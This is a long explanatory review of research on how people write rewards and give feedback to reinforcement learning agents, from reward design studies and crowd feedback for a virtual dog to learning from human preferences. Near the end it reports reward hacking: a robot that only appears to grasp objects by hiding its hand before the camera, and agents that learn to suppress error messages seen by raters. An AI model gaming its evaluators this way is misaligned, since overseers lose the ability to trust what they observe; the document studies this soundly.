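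To test how much the settings matter, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. They ranked the rewards by how much the agents ate during training, then changed a setting and ranked them again. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Under the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents were fed on about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, and on about 13,000 with 0.99. Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so some of this is not overfitting in the usual sense. But rankings also differed between learning algorithms with the same discount factor, and the highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25.

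Booth and colleagues tested the participants' own rewards by checking whether people had discarded a better reward than the one they submitted. For the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easiest layout, they retrained agents on every reward tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a participant as having overfitted if, with at least one algorithm, a discarded reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, or four steps per episode. Fifteen of the 22 (68%) had overfitted by this measure.

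P20 is an extreme case. With the DDQN algorithm, the agent was fed for a total of 1,031 steps under P20's submitted reward, [−5, 15, 5, 100], and 138,092 steps under a reward P20 had tried and dropped, [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1]. The two rewards have similar proportions, but the numbers in the submitted one are up to 150 times as large. Booth and colleagues suspect that large rewards can stop some algorithms from settling on a good policy.

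The 68% figure is probably on the high side. Participants tried about four rewards each, so a submitted reward was typically compared with three others on each of three algorithms, and doing worse in any of the nine comparisons counted as overfitting. When Booth and colleagues instead compared averages over the three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted. Neither test used the participant's own algorithm and settings, so the results show that many people passed over a reward that would have worked better elsewhere, but not that the one they submitted worked better in their own setup. Some may have chosen badly rather than overfitted.

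### Treating a written reward as evidence

One response to these errors is to treat the written reward as evidence of what its author wants, rather than taking it literally. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced this approach, called inverse reward design, in 2017. The reward's author presumably chose numbers that lead to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, but those numbers may mean little in other situations.

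The method starts with a set of candidate aims. For each candidate r*, it asks how likely someone with that aim would be to write the reward r̃:

$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\propto \exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[R^*(\tau)\mid \pi_{\tilde r}]\big)$$

Here π_r̃ is the policy that the written reward produces in the situations the author considered, and R* is that policy's return under the candidate aim. The constant β represents the author's assumed competence. Bayes' rule then turns these likelihoods into a probability for each candidate. The remaining step is to choose a risk-averse policy based on those probabilities, as described in *Risk Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a forum post that extends the method.

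P23's reward shows how this could help. Suppose P23 had only nearby food in mind, and either meant the numbers literally or just wanted the agent to eat. With nearby food, both aims lead to the same behaviour, so P23 could plausibly have written this reward with either aim. With distant food, the aims conflict. Drinking forever earns 0.45 per step if P23 meant the numbers literally, but 0 if P23 just wanted the agent to eat. Walking to the food earns 0.39 and 0.23 respectively. A cautious agent that compares the worst outcome of each option will walk, because 0.23 is better than 0.

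Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since many rewards were valid in easy layouts and failed in hard ones. The method gets less information from a reward that fails even in the situations its author considered. Five of the 30 rewards were invalid in the easiest layout. The method also cannot recover an aim missing from the list of candidates.

### Combining rewards from many people

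Inverse reward design tries to learn more from one person's reward. In *Mitigating Reward Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning Using Multiple Independent Reward Specifications*, a funding proposal on Manifund, the reinforcement learning researchers Peter Vamplew, Cameron Foale and Richard Dazeley propose collecting rewards from several people instead. Each person would read the same task description and write a reward without consulting the others. The agent would receive all the rewards at once and follow a rule for combining them.

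In the first six months, the researchers would use the rewards that Booth and colleagues collected. Over the next six months, about 100 Prolific workers would each spend half an hour writing rewards for a more complex task. The budget for these workers is about $600, based on Prolific's recommended rate of $12 an hour, before its fee. In both stages, the researchers would compare the combined agent with agents trained on each reward separately, using a true task metric that none of the agents can see.

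The proposal lists several rules for combining the rewards. The agent could maximise their mean or their median. It could also use maximin, which means choosing the policy whose lowest score under any of the rewards is as high as possible. With distant food, all three can correct P25's mistake if the other rewards are good ones. In this example, the other two are rewards that participants tried during Booth and colleagues' study, and the figures are rewards per step from the same rough calculation:

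| Reward function | Drink forever | Walk to food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| P25: [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| [−1, −0.9, 0, 1] | −0.91 | −0.53 |
| [−0.4, −0.5, 0, 1] | −0.49 | −0.14 |
| Mean | −0.41 | −0.25 |
| Median | −0.49 | −0.14 |
| Minimum | −0.91 | −0.53 |

Walking has the higher score under every rule, so the agent goes to the food. The outcome is different for the submitted rewards of P20, P23, P25 and P28:

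| Reward function | Drink forever | Walk to food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| P20: [−5, 15, 5, 100] | 13.00 | 24.21 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| P25: [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| P28: [−1, −0.05, −0.25, 1] | −0.15 | −0.21 |
| Mean | 3.37 | 6.07 |
| Median | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Minimum | −0.15 | −0.21 |

Now the median and maximin keep the agent at the water. The mean sends it to the food, but only because P20 wrote much larger numbers than everyone else. Dividing P20's numbers by 100 doesn't change the best policy under that reward, but it makes the mean favour drinking too, by 0.15 to 0.08. Booth and colleagues discuss these four rewards to illustrate faults, so they are not a fair sample of the 30. The four rewards still show that a combination can fail when most of its members share a mistake, and that the mean can choose correctly only because one person wrote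 larger numbers.

### Scale, memory and numbers of people

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recognise that differences in scale are a problem. One participant in the original study tried [−100, −55, 50, 100], and if these rewards were averaged with others between −1 and 1, they would effectively determine the mean alone. Rescaling everyone's rewards to the same range is an obvious remedy, but it removes information if some people used small numbers on purpose.

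Maximin is also sensitive to where people put zero. In a task of fixed length, subtracting 10 from all four of one person's numbers doesn't change the best policy under that person's reward. But that reward would then almost always give the lowest score, so the other people's rewards would have little effect on which policy maximin selects.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, discuss a rule that avoids the problem of scale, the Nash social welfare function. For d people whose rewards give a policy the returns v₁ to v_d, it is

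$$\mathrm{NSW}(v)=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{d}v_i\Big)^{1/d}$$

Multiplying one person's numbers by 100 multiplies the product by 100 for every policy, so the order of the policies stays the same. However, the rule makes sense only for positive returns, because two negative returns multiply to a positive one. Many of the specialists' rewards give negative returns. Adding a constant can make them positive, but then we again have to decide where to put zero.

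The mean has a practical advantage, because averaging the returns is the same as averaging the four numbers at each step. The result is an ordinary reward function that any algorithm can use. The median and maximin have to be applied to the totals, which makes learning harder. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give an example with two rewards. The first step earns 4 points under one reward, picked at random with equal chances, and 0 under the other. The agent then chooses which of the two receives another 4. An agent that remembers the first step can bring both totals to 4 every time, but one that sees only its current situation will guess wrong half the time, so the lower total will average 2.

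An agent of this kind therefore has to keep track of its rewards after training ends. This is easy in the Hungry Thirsty task, where hunger and thirst determine every reward, but it could be difficult for a robot whose rewards depend on sensors available only in the laboratory.

The number of people is another obstacle. Each person's reward is a separate objective, so a hundred Prolific workers would supply a hundred objectives, while most research on multi-objective methods considers only two to four, according to Vamplew and colleagues. Any method other than the mean would need either a new algorithm or a way to reduce the crowd to a few representative rewards.

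It is unclear whether anyone funded the project, and no results from it appear to have been published by early December 2026. The team received about $83,000 from the charity Founders Pledge in 2024, but Federation University's *Improving the safety of advanced AI systems* (2024) describes that grant as support for other work on multi-objective learning. Vamplew and Foale's 2026 paper uses the minimum as a combining rule but does not test it on rewards from different people.

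### Do people make different mistakes?

The plan depends on people making different mistakes. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley expect errors in independently written rewards to be largely uncorrelated. They name strongly correlated errors as one of the two main risks to the project, but call them very unlikely given Booth and colleagues' analysis.

That analysis suggests that participants' errors are not independent. If 83% of them rank situations by how good they are, they share a source of systematic error. P23, P25 and P28 chose quite different numbers, but with distant food all three rewards favour staying at the water. Prolific workers may well share this fault. Booth and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-experts who gave an agent feedback also paid little attention to how rewards add up.

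Even independent errors would cancel out only if most people were right, or if they were wrong in different directions. In the 6×6 grid with food and water in opposite corners, 4 of 12 specialists wrote a valid reward. If each member of an eleven-person group independently had a one-in-three chance of being right, a majority would be right only 12% of the time. In the hardest layout of the 4×4 grid, 10 of 18 rewards were valid, so a vote might have narrowly succeeded. Averaging the rewards takes account of how strongly each one favours one policy, so it could sometimes do better than a vote if the rewards are on comparable scales.

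The proposal was inspired by software engineering at NASA in the late 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority's output when the programs disagree. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both will fail on about one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

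Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the other 21 were right on more than 99% of inputs. But several programs failed on the same input substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. When Knight and Leveson asked the students, who had worked separately, which parts had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

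Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misrepresenting it. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), a survey, cites a 2003 study that defended independence, but it also lists *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) among the experiments that questioned it. Larry Lee and John Kelly, who co-wrote the 1991 paper, also wrote the NASA-era studies that Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley cite as their inspiration.

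Combining can still help when errors are correlated. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Single programs failed 387 times on average. When Ron and colleagues had every possible group of three programs vote, the groups failed 131 times on average.

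Of the 17,296 groups of three, 11,844 never failed. Given the average across all groups, the remaining third must have failed about 415 times each, slightly more than the average single program. Voting did nothing for groups in which two members shared a serious fault. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged less than one failure.

These programs were also far more reliable than the specialists' rewards. On average, each program was right on well over 99% of inputs, so in most groups the majority was right. Combining rewards from a crowd is much less likely to work if half or more of the writers are wrong about the same layout.

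Recruiting a more varied crowd may not be enough to prevent shared faults. In a later analysis of the missile programs' faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce shared failures. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley also suggest adding rewards written by language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that such rewards typically score far higher on benchmarks than those written by people, though some of the resulting robots flail or press dangerously hard on a patient's arm. But Ron and colleagues found shared faults across different companies' coding agents and across programming languages, and traced many of them to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. People and models writing rewards from the same task description will also face the same difficult passages.

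Anyone could run a first test of the plan without recruiting a new crowd, because Booth and colleagues have published their data. The test would run each participant's reward through all 12 layouts and count how often several rewards fail in the same layout. Some of these joint failures would occur only because certain layouts are harder for everyone, but they still matter for a combining rule, because the agent gets the wrong answer whatever the cause.

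## Mechanical Turk workers rewarding a virtual dog

Mechanical Turk workers who trained a virtual dog to walk into a house praised it for steps in the right direction. A dog trying to maximize its total reward could therefore walk in a loop to collect the praise repeatedly and never go in. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, found this pattern of praise in most of the workers they tested. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, then let workers train dogs that learned from their feedback. The workers were as short-sighted about how rewards add up as the specialists in the Hungry Thirsty task, but their feedback still contained enough information to teach the whole task to the right kind of learner.

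### The dog, the path and the garden

The dog moves on a grid of nine tiles. It starts at A, and a path leads through B, C and D to the house. The other four tiles are garden:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| C (path) | D (path) | House |
| B (path) | E (garden) | Garden |
| A (start) | F (garden) | Garden |

Workers had to teach the dog to follow the path into the house, a route of four steps, and stay out of the garden. After each step, they set a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1). The instructions described the scale as balanced, so that a shock was as bad as treats were good.

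In the first experiment, 39 workers each watched 24 different dogs take one step. The 24 steps were all the possible steps on the grid, so Ho and colleagues got a complete table of each worker's feedback.

### A loop with a net gain

A loop with rewards f₀ to fₙ is a positive reward cycle if it brings the agent back to its starting point with a net gain:

$$f_0+\gamma f_1+\gamma^2 f_2+\dots+\gamma^n f_n>0$$

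The loop that Ho and colleagues examined follows the path as far as D and returns to the start through the garden. Suppose a worker praises every step along the path or out of the garden, and scolds every step into the garden or within it:

| Step | Feedback | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | Praise | +0.5 |
| B to C | Praise | +0.5 |
| C to D | Praise | +0.5 |
| D to E, into the garden | Scolding | −0.5 |
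| E to F, within the garden | Scolding | −0.5 |
| F to A, out of the garden | Praise | +0.5 |
| Whole loop | | +1.0 |

The real workers were slightly more generous. Their feedback around the loop totaled +1.20 on average, and 36 of the 39 gave more reward than punishment. They do not seem to have thought that the scolding would cancel out the praise. About nine in ten said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

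The dog stays outside only if the loop gives a higher return than finishing the task, so a net gain from the loop is not always enough. The 2019 paper includes this stricter condition in its formal definition. Suppose going into the house earns treats and ends the day, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Walking straight in returns 2.08 and repeating the six-step loop forever returns 2.04, so going in is slightly better. But if the dog shortens the loop by stepping from E directly back to B, it gets three praises for every scolding and its return rises to 2.88. With γ at 0.99, even the six-step loop returns 17.0, against 2.46 for the house. When Ho and colleagues calculated the best policy for each worker's actual feedback at that discount factor, 38 of the 39 policies led the dog back to a tile it had already visited.

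Pooling the workers' feedback would not have removed the loop, because the pooled total around it is the average of the individual totals, +1.20. For any agent that maximises reward, the workers shared a systematic error.

Ho and colleagues sorted the workers by how similar their feedback was and found two large groups of equal size. One group rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. The other rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could earn rewards by pacing between two tiles. Only one worker gave feedback suited to a reward maximiser.

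The scale mixed treats and shocks, which look like incentives, with praise and scolding, which look more like messages, and this might have confused people. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 workers to check. Half had a scale of physical responses (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and half had only spoken ones. The feedback contained a positive reward cycle for 36 of the 40 workers with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the spoken one.

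### When the dog improves

People might praise each step only until the dog knows the way. To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 workers train a single dog over eight "game days". Whatever feedback it received, the dog followed a script in which it gradually improved, walked perfectly on days six and seven, and took the six-step loop on day eight. All the workers thought it was at least somewhat responsive to their feedback. On the last day, 24 of the 37 still gave a net gain around the loop, and the average was +0.67.

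The loop earned less reward after a longer run of success. In a version with 41 workers and seven perfect days, its average total fell to 0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.55), so the true value could be zero. Workers still rewarded the correct steps on the path, by about 0.43 each. Ho and colleagues point out that anyone trying to remove the loop could easily have made its total negative.

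The decline is somewhat reassuring, but it came after a week of perfect behaviour. A dog that discovers the loop early never behaves perfectly for a week, so its trainer may have no reason to stop encouraging it.

### Two ways to learn from praise

Ho and colleagues compared two kinds of learner. A reward maximiser treats feedback as income. It values an action a in state s by the feedback it gets now plus the most it can expect to collect later:

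$$Q(s_t,a_t)=f_t+\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma f_{t+1}+\gamma^2 f_{t+2}+\dots\big]$$

It then chooses the action with the highest Q.

The other learner, which they call action-signalling, treats feedback as evidence about which policy the trainer has in mind. It starts with a probability for every candidate policy π* and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\pi^*\mid h_t)\propto P(\pi^*)\prod_{i=0}^{t}P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*)$$

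Here h_t is the history of steps and feedback so far. The last factor is the probability that a trainer with policy π* in mind would give feedback f_i to that step. In the experiment, it was

$$P(f\mid \text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2f}},\qquad P(f\mid \text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{2f}}$$

Praise (0.5) therefore multiplies the odds that a step is correct by e, or about 2.7, and treats multiply them by about 7.4. Doing nothing leaves the odds unchanged.

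Suppose the dog is at D and considers its three possible moves equally likely to be correct. A scolding for stepping into the garden lowers the probability that this move is correct from 33% to 16%, and raises the probability for each of the other two, entering the house and going back to C, to 42%. If the dog then tries the house and gets treats, the probability that entering the house is correct rises to 84%. Extra praise elsewhere on the path makes the dog surer of the praised steps, but never makes the loop more attractive than the house.

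### Six dogs that learned

In the main 2019 test, 180 workers each trained a dog controlled by one of six algorithms. Training lasted ten game days, each ending when the dog reached the house or had taken ten steps. The dog followed its current policy 80% of the time and tried another move the rest of the time. Workers were told that their bonus depended on how well the dog would do alone afterwards.

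Four of the algorithms maximised reward. Two were model-free, meaning they learned the value of each step by trial and error. The other two were model-based, meaning they had a map of the grid and could plan a route as soon as they learned the reward for each step. Each type had a neutral version and an optimistic one, which started with high reward estimates and therefore explored more.

The remaining two algorithms were action-signalling. One gave equal probability to all 2,592 possible policies, where a policy assigns one move to each of the eight tiles outside the house. The other used only the 398 policies that would be best under some labelling of the tiles as good, bad or neutral.

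All six algorithms eventually learned to enter the house when a simulated trainer gave a large reward for entering from the path, punished steps into the garden or backwards, and did not reward progress. When the trainer rewarded each correct step instead, mainly the action-signalling dogs succeeded.

The results with real workers resembled those of the second simulation. All six kinds of dog learned to stay on the path, with no detectable difference between them in the last four days. But only the action-signalling dogs consistently went into the house. The reward maximisers tended to walk about on the path, collecting praise.

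Model-free dogs reached the house more often than model-based ones, and neutral dogs more often than optimistic ones. Ho and colleagues explain that the more successful dogs were worse at maximising reward, so they sometimes settled for a route they already knew, whereas better planners found the loop.

Workers did not reduce the rewards that the dogs were exploiting. They praised reward-maximising dogs about as much as action-signalling dogs for the first three steps of the route. The model-based dogs, which were best at exploiting this praise, received slightly more of it than the model-free dogs.

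Ho and colleagues ran the test twice more, with 180 new workers each time. In one version, the dog never made random moves, which made its policy easier to see. In the other, the learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet. In both, workers again had more success with learners that treated feedback as a signal.

### Information in the wrong form

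These results indicate that the learning rule was mostly responsible for the failure. Workers gave similar praise to both kinds of learner, and one kind learned the whole task from it. The feedback was informative about which steps were correct, and it was a misspecified reward only when an algorithm tried to maximize its total.

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues argue in *Social is special* (2017) that people generally learn from praise in this way. A student whose mentor praises clear sentences may keep writing them after the mentor stops reading. A pure reward maximiser would have no reason to continue once the praise ended.

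The experiments are stronger evidence against the incentive theory than for the exact signalling rule. Nearly half the workers in the first experiment praised steps onto the path in either direction. A dog that gets the same praise for going from B to C as from C to B cannot learn which way the house is by reading praise as "correct". Ho and colleagues suggest that these workers may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it the rest.

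Workers might also have set better incentives if they had known how the dog learned. The three versions of the main test varied the algorithm, the random moves and the learner's appearance, but none compared workers who understood the learning rule with workers who did not. A short explanation of the rule might help, although specialists who understand reinforcement learning also create positive reward cycles.

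### Rewards that cancel around a loop

If an agent has to maximise reward, its designer can restrict the extra rewards to a form that makes loops worthless. The problem was familiar before the dog experiments. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle and got a reward for progress towards its destination. It learned to ride in circles. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that rewards for progress are safe if they have the form

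$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The potential Φ is a number that the designer assigns to each state, for example according to how close it is to the house. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Around a loop of n steps that starts and ends at s₀, all the potentials in between cancel, leaving

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^iF(s_i,s_{i+1})=(\gamma^n-1)\,\Phi(s_0)$$

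With no discounting (γ = 1), the total is exactly zero. In the table above, the dog earns 1.5 by walking from A to D. For the rewards to cancel, the dog would have to lose 1.5 on the return through the garden, but it loses only 0.5.

Adding rewards of this form never changes which policy is best, however badly the designer chooses the potentials. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions, no other added reward except one that rescales the original is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every task.

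Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy of an existing reward function. The dogs had no reward besides the workers' feedback, so there was no best policy to preserve. If the designer converted all the feedback into potential differences and added nothing else, every policy would be equally good, as if every reward were zero. Someone would still have to supply a reward for reaching the house.

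The method also limits what the crowd can contribute. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, adding these rewards has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of each action's value. Good advice from workers could therefore start the agent with better estimates, but it could not define the task.

### Looking only one step ahead

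Another remedy is to make the agent short-sighted. TAMER, which interprets feedback as a full evaluation of an action, learns to predict a person's feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. This amounts to setting γ to 0. At D, such a dog compares treats for entering the house with a scolding for entering the garden, and it enters the house without considering the praise it could collect later.

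Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, tested how far an agent should look ahead. People trained a simulated robot to reach a goal on a grid of 30 tiles, at least 19 steps from the start, by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. The robot performed best with a low discount factor (γ), and its performance collapsed as γ approached 1. Of the trainers, 86.6% had created positive circuits, which are loops of behavior that earn net positive reward, so the problem also occurs outside the garden task used by Ho and colleagues.

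A short-sighted agent learns which step to take in each place but not what the steps are for, so the trainer has to manage its behaviour in detail. If something blocks the usual route, the agent can't look for another way to the goal, because it has learned only the approved steps. TAMER also does badly with a trainer who gives correct incentives. If the dog gets treats for entering the house and nothing for the steps before it, a dog that looks only one step ahead has no reason to leave A.

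Knox and Stone therefore tried a different change, making the task continuous. In the original version, reaching the goal ended the run, so the agent could earn no more reward. In the continuing version, the agent went straight back to the start and kept earning reward. It could then learn successfully with γ at 0.99, and it coped better with changes to its surroundings.

The dog's rewards show why this can work. Ignoring discounting, a dog that returns to A whenever it enters the house earns 2.5 every four steps, or 0.625 per step. Going into the house is now better than the four-step loop through the garden, which yields only 0.25 per step. But if a worker praises every step on the path, the dog earns 0.5 per step by pacing. If that worker also gives only praise for entering the house, the complete route yields 0.5 per step too, and the dog has no reason to prefer it.

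The continuing version also worked less well when the agent mainly updated its estimates for nearby tiles. Many algorithms for larger problems learn this way because they cannot recalculate the value of every state after each piece of feedback. In Knox and Stone's tests, these agents again had trouble with trainers who were generous with rewards.

### Feedback on the current policy

The remaining approach is for the algorithm to account for how people change their feedback as the learner improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) gave Mechanical Turk workers another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog walked straight through the green tiles, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round, it always took the detour.

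Workers' ratings of the first step of that detour depended on what they had seen the dog do before. On a scale from −50 to 50, the average was +9.8 if the dog had walked through the green tiles, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route. These ratings would be contradictory under an algorithm that assumes a fixed reward for each step.

COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this finding, treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

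$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$$

Q is the return from taking action a and then following the current policy π, and V is the return from following π all along. As in the thermostat example, the advantage falls to zero once the agent always takes that action, so a loop that the agent already follows pays nothing. After each piece of feedback f, COACH adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}$$

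where α sets the size of the adjustment. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, and negative feedback makes it less likely.

On a small wheeled robot with a camera, COACH learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simplest and tended to forget them. In one test, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach TAMER to stay still, and later rewarded it once for staying. Because this reward was smaller, TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying, and the robot drove off. These results are weak evidence about crowds because the trainer was one of the paper's authors.

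People's feedback also matches the advantage only roughly. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but workers gave it feedback of −18.3. Ho and colleagues' workers still rewarded correct steps after a week of perfect behaviour, when the advantage should also have been zero.

Such departures matter because COACH can spread feedback over earlier actions, which helps with delayed reactions but also lets later praise strengthen the steps that led to it. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges when feedback represents an immediate reward, an advantage, or 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. E-COACH also did well with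 all three types of feedback in a simulation on a 10×10 grid.

The proof for correct-or-wrong feedback assumes that an agent can keep earning a point at every step forever. The dog cannot, because the episode ends when it enters the house. From D, entering the house earns one final point. Stepping back to C earns nothing, but returning to D earns a point, and the dog can repeat this indefinitely for a discounted return of 4.74 when γ is 0.9. An algorithm that maximises the discounted sum of this feedback would therefore make the dog loop again, even though every judgement was right.

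### More capable agents

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) combines COACH with a deep neural network and tests it in the three-dimensional game Minecraft, where the agent learns from raw images and human feedback. The experiments compare the new algorithm with the original COACH and a deep version of TAMER. They do not repeat Ho and colleagues' test of whether ordinary people's feedback contains loops that a reward maximiser would exploit.

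The dog experiments give some reason to expect that greater ability would make the problem worse for a reward maximiser, since the dogs that could plan reached the house less often than those that learned by trial and error. Whether this holds outside a nine-tile grid depends on how the agent receives feedback. An agent that gets approval for each step of a long task could have a loop to exploit if repeating an approved step earns more reward than finishing, whereas a chatbot that gets one score for a complete answer has no such loop within that answer.

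## Contractors comparing video clips, and crowd feedback for robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm taught simulated robots to walk and software agents to play Atari video games by choosing between pairs of very short clips. They gave much less feedback than the virtual dog's trainers, who rated every step. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and a reward model scored the rest. The roughly five hours of work needed for one game would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

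### Clips and instructions

While the agent practised and tried to earn a high score from the reward model, the system sent pairs of clips from this practice to a contractor and adjusted the reward model to fit the contractor's answers. Each clip lasted one or two seconds. The contractor picked the better clip, declared a tie or clicked "can't tell", and the system discarded any pair marked "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds. The robot tasks used 700 comparisons each and the games 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time.

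The system trained three reward models, each on a different sample of the answers, and chose the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

Christiano and colleagues told contractors to select the clip in which better things happened, and added, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." They said that Hopper, a one-legged robot, should move to the right, and that if two clips were about equal in this respect, the one with the robot higher up was better. In the game Qbert, changing the colour of blocks was good and jumping off the side was very bad. Contractors played each Atari game for five minutes before judging clips from it.

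The guidance was so specific that the contractors were mostly applying an objective the researchers had already put into words. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an agent can learn an objective from quick judgements than that non-experts can define one.

### Results against the true reward

Christiano and colleagues knew the true reward for each task and hid it from the agents, even blacking out the score on the Atari screen. They compared agents trained on the contractors' comparisons with agents trained directly on the true reward. They also trained agents on synthetic comparisons, in which a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward.

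On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot. There, human comparisons clearly did better, apparently because raters were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

The Atari games were harder. Human feedback usually did as well as the same number of synthetic comparisons or slightly worse, and it often only matched 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, and worked at an uneven pace, so that many answers covered the same narrow stretch of the agent's training. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

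In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on contractors' comparisons beat the one trained on the true score. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom earns any points to learn from. Contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing. Rewarding progress had led the virtual dogs to loop for more reward instead of entering the house, but comparisons may make such loops less rewarding. When contractors prefer a clip in which the car advances to one in which it falls back, the reward model can learn to penalise falling back.

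The results with human feedback come from a single run per task, while those with synthetic feedback are averages over three or five runs. One of the researchers also supplied the feedback for two of the eight robot tasks. The researchers themselves compared the clips for the best-known result, a Hopper that learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, so it isn't evidence about non-experts either.

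Even perfect answers were not enough if they all came at the start of training. In one test, the program supplied all its comparisons before the agent had learned to play Pong. The resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. New comparisons during training can correct this, because they cover the behaviour that the current reward model encourages.

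*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) later combined comparisons with recordings of expert play. The agents beat plain imitation in seven of nine games, but the researchers still found reward hacking, in which an agent exploits errors in the reward model.

### The hand in front of the camera

Careful raters can also give misleading answers if the clip leaves out something important. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same project, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

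A single camera gives little information about distance, so a hand hovering in front of an object can look much like a hand that has closed around it. Raters who preferred the clip that looked more like a grasp made a sensible choice given what they could see. But their answers trained the reward model to score the appearance of a grasp highly, and the agent learned to produce that appearance.

More raters would not have solved the problem, because the error was systematic and came from the camera view they would all have shared. OpenAI dealt with it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

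Raters who see only video can also miss part of an objective. The usual rewards for the simulated robots include a penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues dropped this penalty because people cannot see torque in a video. Without a separate penalty, training on such clips does not discourage torques that strain a robot's motors.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses the same problem for an agent that runs commands on a computer while the rater sees only a log of the output. If raters think the agent is unlikely to be hiding errors, training can teach it to suppress error messages. If they are too suspicious, it can learn to fill the log with details they would rather not read.

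### Reward collected or decisions made

Contractors judged whole clips, but a reward model has to give a number to each step. Christiano and colleagues therefore added up the rewards in each clip and used the total, called the clip's partial return, as its score in the Bradley–Terry formula. This method assumes that people tend to prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward.

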